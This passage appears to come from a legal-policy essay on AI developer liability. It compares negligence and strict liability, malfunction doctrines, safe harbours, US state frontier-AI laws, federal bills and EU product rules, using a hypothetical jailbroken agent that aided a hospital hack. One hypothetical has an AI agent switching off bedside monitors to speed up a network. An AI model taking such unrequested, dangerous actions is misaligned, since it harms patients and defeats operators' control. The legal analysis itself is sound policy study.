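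Suppose that Alder's model would cause $10 million of expected harm if Alder kept it on its servers and $15 million if Alder published the weights. Victims could trace 80% of the harm to Alder in the first case but only 20% in the second. Under strict liability, Alder would expect to pay $8 million if it kept the model on its servers and $3 million if it published, so it would save money by choosing the more dangerous release. Under negligence, a jury might find Alder careless for publishing the weights but not for keeping them on its servers. Alder would then expect to pay $3 million if it published and nothing if it didn't, so it would choose the safer release. But if juries wrongly blamed the server release more than 37.5% of the time, Alder would expect to pay more than $3 million for it and would again save money by publishing.

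Internal records could also hurt a developer under strict liability. Evidence that Alder knew of the danger could still bring punitive damages and lead a jury to award more for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish those awards, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would be a serious loss, since ordinary compensation can deter too little. Weil would instead expand punitive damages to cover the creation of risks too large to insure, without requiring proof of malice or recklessness. Developers would then gain less by avoiding knowledge of their risks. But a jury would have to estimate how large the risk had been, and the developer's own analysis might be the best evidence of that.

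Another objection concerns harms that would bankrupt the developer. In Ramakrishnan's earlier example of a possible $200 billion catastrophe, the developer has only $5 billion, so it can lose no more than that. The table shows its expected costs, assuming a court applying negligence would accept the advanced safety programme as reasonable care.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost under strict liability | Total expected cost under negligence |
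|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer saves money by stopping at the basic programme. Negligence gives it a reason to buy the advanced one if that would be enough to avoid paying for the catastrophe. This partly supports Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence. But a court that applied the Hand formula correctly would require the comprehensive programme, and the developer would then find it cheaper to buy the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Neither rule therefore makes the developer take enough care to prevent a harm this large.

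Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability would lead developers to withhold useful abilities. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses a piece of code has a reason to refuse every request for it, even if most users would do something harmless or valuable with it. Weil's solution is for governments to subsidise AI development that benefits outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about that request, and that legislatures could hardly design a separate subsidy for every useful ability. He is right about general-purpose models, but his argument is weaker for an ability with few legitimate uses.

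State legislators have considered something close to strict liability. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a Rhode Island bill that would make developers pay for certain injuries to people who weren't using the model, if the same act by a human would have been negligent or intentional. A careful developer could still be liable, so the bill would raise many of the same objections.

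### Letting a jury infer carelessness from what the model did

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine. If an AI model does something comparable to a serious crime or plainly violates expectations of safety, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the jury could infer that the developer was careless without any other evidence of breach. The developer could still try to prove that it took reasonable care. In a stronger version, the jury would have to find a breach unless the developer proved otherwise.

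The idea extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which applies to accidents that ordinarily happen because someone was negligent. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

Under this doctrine a developer gains less from having no records, because the jury can find a breach without them. The developer may also need good test results to rebut the inference. In the worked example, the victim would no longer have to prove that a reasonable developer would have run the test, and d would rise from 0.41 to 0.51. The doctrine would also help plaintiffs who can't find an expert witness. Many of the people who understand these models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them, and independent testing groups need the developers' permission to access the models.

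One objection is that plaintiffs would have less reason to investigate how developers make decisions, and such investigations have sometimes exposed dangers in other industries. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. He also expects plaintiffs to keep investigating because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages. The early complaints against OpenAI support that prediction, since they make detailed allegations about rushed testing.

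A more difficult objection is that a single failure is weak evidence of carelessness when a chatbot has a huge number of conversations. Over a billion conversations, a very good safeguard that fails in one out of ten million will still fail 100 times, and some of those failures will be appalling. The doctrine can deal with this if the developer has measured its failure rate and can show it to the jury, which is another reason to test. But a judge should tell jurors how many conversations there were, or they may treat a rare failure as proof of a bad process.

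The doctrine would probably not help Alder's patient much. The attacker deliberately got past the safeguards, and security staff might legitimately ask for similar code. Ramakrishnan's examples are easier cases because the model did something almost no reasonable developer would want it to do.

### Keeping self-criticism out of court

Existing rules on legal privilege fit routine red teaming poorly, so a legislature or court could create a separate privilege for self-critical analysis. It would let a company withhold candid reviews of its own mistakes from plaintiffs. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington, D.C. refused to let a plaintiff see the minutes of meetings where hospital staff had reviewed a patient's death. He reasoned that doctors would not speak frankly if their criticisms could be used in a malpractice case.

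Other courts have been sceptical. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to let a shipping company withhold its routine safety reviews from an injured seaman. It thought companies had plenty of other reasons to do such reviews, including avoiding the accidents that lead to lawsuits. Red teaming before a release looks much more like those routine reviews than like a meeting about a patient's death.

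A more serious difficulty in the worked example is that privilege could discourage Alder from fixing a hazard it has found. If plaintiffs can use the test report, ignoring the hazard has an expected cost of $50 million, so Alder pays $15 million for the fix. If privilege reduces the chance of having to pay to 20%, the expected cost falls to $10 million, and Alder saves money by leaving the hazard in place. Privilege would not change the basic choice between paying $4 million to test and fix and paying $10 million × d to stay ignorant.

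Privilege would help more with the pessimistic version of the example, in which juries punish a company for documenting a hazard it tried to fix. A narrow rule could address that fear by protecting staff discussion but not test results. Congress made a similar compromise for health care in 2005, when it protected certain reports that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations but left ordinary medical records available to plaintiffs. An equivalent rule for AI would protect a tester's email speculating about what went wrong, but the patient would still get the log showing that three prompts had worked.

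### Rewarding developers that test and disclose

A safe harbour gives a company legal protection if it meets certain conditions. AI Frontiers describes a California bill, SB 813, that would have shielded AI developers from some liability claims if they complied with standards set by third parties. Wagner's immunity for full public testing would work similarly. Either could make a developer less afraid of its own test results, and Wagner's would also make those results public.

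A safe harbour is only as good as the tests it requires. If it required a $200,000 test that could not detect the hazard in Alder's agent, Alder would buy the test and leave other people with the $10 million expected loss. AI Frontiers warns about "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their products safer, and questions whether there are enough qualified independent auditors. Wagner acknowledges that, under her own proposal, a manufacturer that had done only the minimal tests would have little legal reason to follow up a bad result, because the plaintiff would again have to prove causation.

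A better safe harbour would create a presumption of reasonable care that a plaintiff could rebut. It would cover only the risks the developer had tested for and disclosed, and would expire when the model changed or new evidence appeared. Developers would value this less than complete immunity, and fewer might test to get it. But a developer should not keep its protection after learning that the test it relied on had missed the danger.

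### Why Ramakrishnan wants regulation before release

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could also change the incentives by adding penalties to tort law. A developer that harmed someone might have to pay extra if it had not looked for the harm and disclosed it, or had not hired competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers might be personally liable if the company had not used such investigators, or had not taken a precaution that a comparable developer took. In the worked example, tripling damages when a developer failed to investigate would lower the threshold for d from 0.4 to about 0.13.

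He doubts that these changes would be enough. Any rule that makes a company pay for the harm it causes also gives it a reason not to produce evidence of that harm. This is especially worrying for AI because so much of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies that create them. Triple damages also add no deterrent for a company that ordinary damages would bankrupt. A developer expecting a ruinous judgment might take more risks, hoping to earn enough from its next model to survive.

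He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their risks and give government officials or independent private experts the power to check their work before anyone gets hurt. If Alder could not release its agent without running the test, it would no longer matter how often courts detected the neglect. Pierce notes that regulators can also act on evidence that a substance might cause some harm across the whole population, whereas a court must find that it probably caused one particular person's injury. A regulator could therefore require a test for a danger that no plaintiff could ever prove.

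In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because nobody understood AI safety well and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He has since changed his mind and now thinks those capabilities are emerging.

Regulation also has weaknesses. In 1997 Wagner argued that courts might be better than regulators at making companies test their products, because manufacturers have more political influence than the scattered people those products might hurt. AI Frontiers questions whether state governments have the expertise to oversee AI developers. And regulators can require only the tests they have thought of. If a tester at Alder sees something strange that the required tests don't cover, the risk of liability for what the company should have known may be its only legal reason to investigate.

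## Do new laws change what a developer should have known?

The new American laws change very little for Alder's patient. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest developers assess their catastrophic risks and publish the results, but courts still apply negligence law to decide whether a forecast was reasonable. The European Union has gone further by making developers liable for defective software even if they took reasonable care.

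A statute can change what a developer should have foreseen by naming a harm. If a law lists cyberattacks on hospitals as a danger of AI models, Alder can hardly argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. If a law requires a risk assessment, Alder can't argue that a reasonable developer wouldn't have done one, and the patient can show the assessment to the jury. A law can also change the burden of proof. The patient normally loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, but Alder would lose if the law required it to prove that nobody could have discovered the danger.

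### What the three states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

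The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and an earlier version of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, use the same definition. The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
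|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published at each release | Summary of risk assessments and results | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
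| Private claims for violations | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded |

Developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The earlier Illinois text delayed that duty until 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the final version on 6 July 2026.

New York nearly wrote a negligence standard into the RAISE Act. The original version would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A court enforcing that ban would have had to decide whether the developer's forecast was reasonable. The governor then negotiated an amendment, which she signed in March 2026 (Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final law requires developers to describe how they handle catastrophic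 risks but drops the ban.

The states also differ in what a developer must know before the deadline for reporting an incident starts to run. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that fails to recognise one may not be late. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the company has learned facts that would justify a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion.

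### Can a victim use a violation in court?

The New York and Illinois laws state that they create no private right of action, so a victim can't sue just because a developer broke them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law contains no such statement. But only the state's attorney general can recover civil penalties under that law, so a court would probably not let victims sue under it either.

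A victim can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, which all three laws preserve, and use the violation to prove breach. The classic American case is *Martin v. Herzog* (New York, 1920), in which a car hit and killed a man who was driving a buggy at night without the lights that state law required. Judge Cardozo held that breaking such a law without an excuse is negligence in itself, which lawyers call negligence per se, and that jurors can't overlook it.

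States give statutory violations different weight. New York still follows Cardozo's rule that an unexcused violation of a state statute is negligence in itself. California presumes that the defendant was negligent unless it shows that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. Illinois treats a violation as evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut.

In all three states, the injury must be of the kind the statute was meant to prevent. The English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874) shows how strict this condition can be. A shipowner illegally carried sheep without pens, and the sea swept the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but their owner lost the case because the law was meant to stop disease spreading between animals.

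Alder's patient has a similar problem, because the AI statutes concern incidents that hurt more than 50 people. She could reply that the number of victims is only the extent of the harm and that the kind of harm is a cyberattack. But the definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and her attacker was directing the model himself. The part of the definition about a model helping someone else covers weapons but not hacking.

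Causation would be hard to prove even if the attack did fit the definition, because failing to publish a summary doesn't give anyone access to a hospital network. A developer's failure to follow its own safety framework would be the most useful violation for a plaintiff, since the framework might require a safeguard that would have stopped the attack. Some judges also refuse to apply negligence per se where the legislature has excluded private claims, because doing so would let plaintiffs bring much the same claim anyway. Such a judge could still let the jury consider the violation as ordinary evidence of carelessness.

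The penalties are too small to replace negligence liability. If Alder's framework required the $2 million filter and Alder left it out, the fine for a first violation would be at most $1 million.

### When a required assessment is honest but too low

Suppose Alder's framework requires its staff to estimate the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack before each release. They honestly estimate 0.1%, and Alder publishes a summary, but a careful team would have estimated 1%. Alder has probably obeyed all three statutes, because they let a developer choose its own methods and thresholds.

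The state could try to use the rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. All three laws exempt a statement if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but unreasonable statement isn't exempt. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed this exemption among the amendments that weakened SB 53.

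But the state would first have to show that Alder's statement was false or misleading, and "our team estimated 0.1%" is true if the team did. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. If courts read the AI laws the same way, the state would have a stronger case over Alder's failure to mention that managers had sent back every estimate above 0.2% than over the estimate itself.

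The patient could sue for negligence whether or not the state took action. Under section 16 of the third Restatement, obeying a safety statute is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find that the defendant should have done more. The statutes may help her most by ensuring that records exist. A developer that redacts a document it has to publish must keep the redacted information for five years. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted version of SB 315, also requires developers to keep the full audit report while the model is available and for five years afterwards. These duties make it somewhat harder for a developer to benefit from not looking for risks.

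Audits may not catch a biased forecast. The Illinois auditors must check whether the developer complied with the law and assess its internal controls, but they don't have to repeat the risk estimate. They could approve a company that followed its written procedure even if that procedure always underestimated the risk. If an auditor reported that managers were overruling only the high estimates, the company would have clear notice of the bias. An earlier draft of California's law included yearly audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law has none.

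### Can a developer blame the AI?

Suppose a California hospital asks Alder's agent to speed up its network, and the agent turns off the bedside monitors because they use too much bandwidth. Alder might argue that nobody at the company told the agent to.

California's AB 316 prevents Alder from using that argument as a defence. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* says that a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not assert that it "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

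Alder could therefore argue that extensive testing had given no sign that the agent would turn off medical equipment, and that no reasonable developer would have expected it. This can sound very similar to the forbidden defence. To tell them apart, a judge could ask whether the argument would still make sense if an ordinary program with a bug had turned off the monitors. Alder could still say that it had tested for this and found nothing, but it would make no sense to say that the program had decided to do it.

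AB 316 doesn't change the standard for judging Alder's forecast. It probably matters more for proximate cause, because without it Alder might have compared its agent to a criminal whose free choice relieves everyone else of responsibility. It doesn't affect the original hospital case much, because a human attacker chose to cause that harm and Alder may still argue that he was at fault.

### What Congress is considering

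Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let individuals, groups of victims and government lawyers sue AI developers under federal law. The senators' summary of the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. The act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier, and states could keep stronger protections.

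PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, reports that the act would treat violations of safety laws as defects and sometimes let a jury infer a defect from the incident itself. A plaintiff might then win without showing that the developer's forecast was unreasonable.

PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, an undated summary on another bill-tracking site, lists the bill as still in committee. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who is retiring.

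Members of Congress proposed two other liability bills in autumn 2026. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal and civil penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Trahan's bill could help people like Alder's patient, who never used the model.

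Congress could also take protections away, because a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this pre-emption. A president can't pre-empt state law by executive order alone. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House order aimed instead at limiting state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

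In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would override state AI laws, create a federal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

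*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a duty under discussion that concerned risks companies already know about. If Congress limited the duty to those risks and also replaced state negligence law, it would abolish constructive knowledge as a basis for AI developers' liability and remove much of their legal reason to look for dangers.

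The exact wording of a federal law would determine whether it blocks the patient's suit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a statute overriding state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked negligence claims. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it allowed a suit over a boat engine with no propeller guard. The federal boating statute overrode only a state "law or regulation" and separately preserved common-law claims. A bill worded like the boating statute might override the RAISE Act but still let the patient sue for negligence.

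### Should publishing a safety plan protect a developer?

Some bills would create a safe harbour for developers that publish safety information. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from certain lawsuits when professionals such as doctors make mistakes using their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing its model and how it should behave, and keep them up to date. A developer that acted recklessly would lose the protection. This bill will also lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

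Illinois legislators considered broader protection from liability in 2026. SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have protected a developer that published its safety plans from liability for a critical harm, such as the death of 100 people, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill that became law that July, SB 315, preserves victims' existing rights.

Supporters of shields argue that developers will publish more if their own documents can't expose them to ruinous liability, and that one clear rule is easier to follow than verdicts from fifty states. They can also argue that jurors will judge any catastrophe in hindsight, which a judge's warning may do little to prevent.

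But a safe harbour can protect a bad plan, and one that excludes only intentional and reckless conduct also rewards sincere optimism. Suppose a $2 million filter would remove a 1% chance of a $1 billion catastrophe. Without the shield, Alder can expect to pay up to

1% × $1 billion = $10 million

in damages if it leaves out the filter, so it has good reason to buy it. With the shield, Alder would pay only if someone proved recklessness, and an honest forecast of 0.1% would make that hard to prove. The Illinois bill would therefore have brought back the defence that Menlove lost in 1837, but only for the largest disasters. A developer would still owe ordinary care to a single patient.

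The RISE Act is easier to defend, because a doctor who relies carelessly on an AI model remains liable to the patient. But the developer may be the only one that could have discovered a flaw in the model.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states implement it through national law, so a victim in Paris would sue under French law. The 1985 directive it replaces left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

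A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Alder's patient could claim for brain damage, but the hospital could not claim for lost revenue. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient if a defect contributed to her injury.

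Courts in many European countries have traditionally given plaintiffs much less access to a company's documents than American courts do. Under the directive, a victim who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include a red-team report. The court can limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

The directive also lets the court presume facts that the victim would otherwise have to prove.

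| What happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
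| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the victim shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one would help Alder's patient most, because she may be unable to explain exactly why an opaque model's safeguards failed. She would still have to show that the model was probably defective, and people may disagree about how much resistance to a determined criminal they are entitled to expect from it.

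### The defence that nobody could have known

A manufacturer can avoid liability for a defective product by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant period includes the time after release while the manufacturer still controls the product. AI developers often keep control of a model for years by running it on their own servers and updating it.

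Alder's 0.1% forecast would carry little weight under this defence. Under the directive's preamble, courts should consider the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the particular company knew. Alder also forecast how often the defect would lead to harm, but the defence depends on whether anyone could discover the defect. By forecasting hospital attacks at all, Alder showed that it knew attackers might get past its safeguards.

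Alder might reply that it knew about jailbreaks in general but not the weakness this attacker used. The English High Court rejected a similar argument under the 1985 directive in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions at a time when doctors knew some blood was infected but had no test to identify which bags. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known. Judges in EU countries don't have to follow an English decision, and they could reasonably treat a new kind of jailbreak as a separate defect.

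Even then, Alder would have to prove that the weakness was undiscoverable from any accessible source. The EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as accessible in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). Its Advocate General, who advises the judges, thought it would be unrealistic to expect a European manufacturer to know about research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. Most AI research appears online in English, so a single paper describing the weakness could defeat Alder's defence. In a negligence claim, by contrast, Alder could argue that a reasonable developer would not yet have relied on such new research.

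Some victims won't face this defence, because Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the 1985 directive and the new directive lets countries keep such rules. Alder released its model in April 2026, before the new rules apply, so the old directive would still govern that version. However, a substantial modification after 9 December could count as a new product.

### What "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means in the EU AI Act

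The AI Act, a separate EU law from 2024, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants, and managers use it to choose which employees to dismiss. The company did not intend this use but could easily have predicted it, and a warning in the manual would not make it unforeseeable.

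Providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, must estimate the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use. The definition fits a general-purpose model less well because almost no use is clearly outside the model's purpose. The act therefore has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious risks to public health and safety.

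A provider that estimates these risks honestly but carelessly may still have failed to do a proper assessment. If a court treated the assessment as a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent injuries like the victim's, it could presume under the Product Liability Directive that the product was defective.
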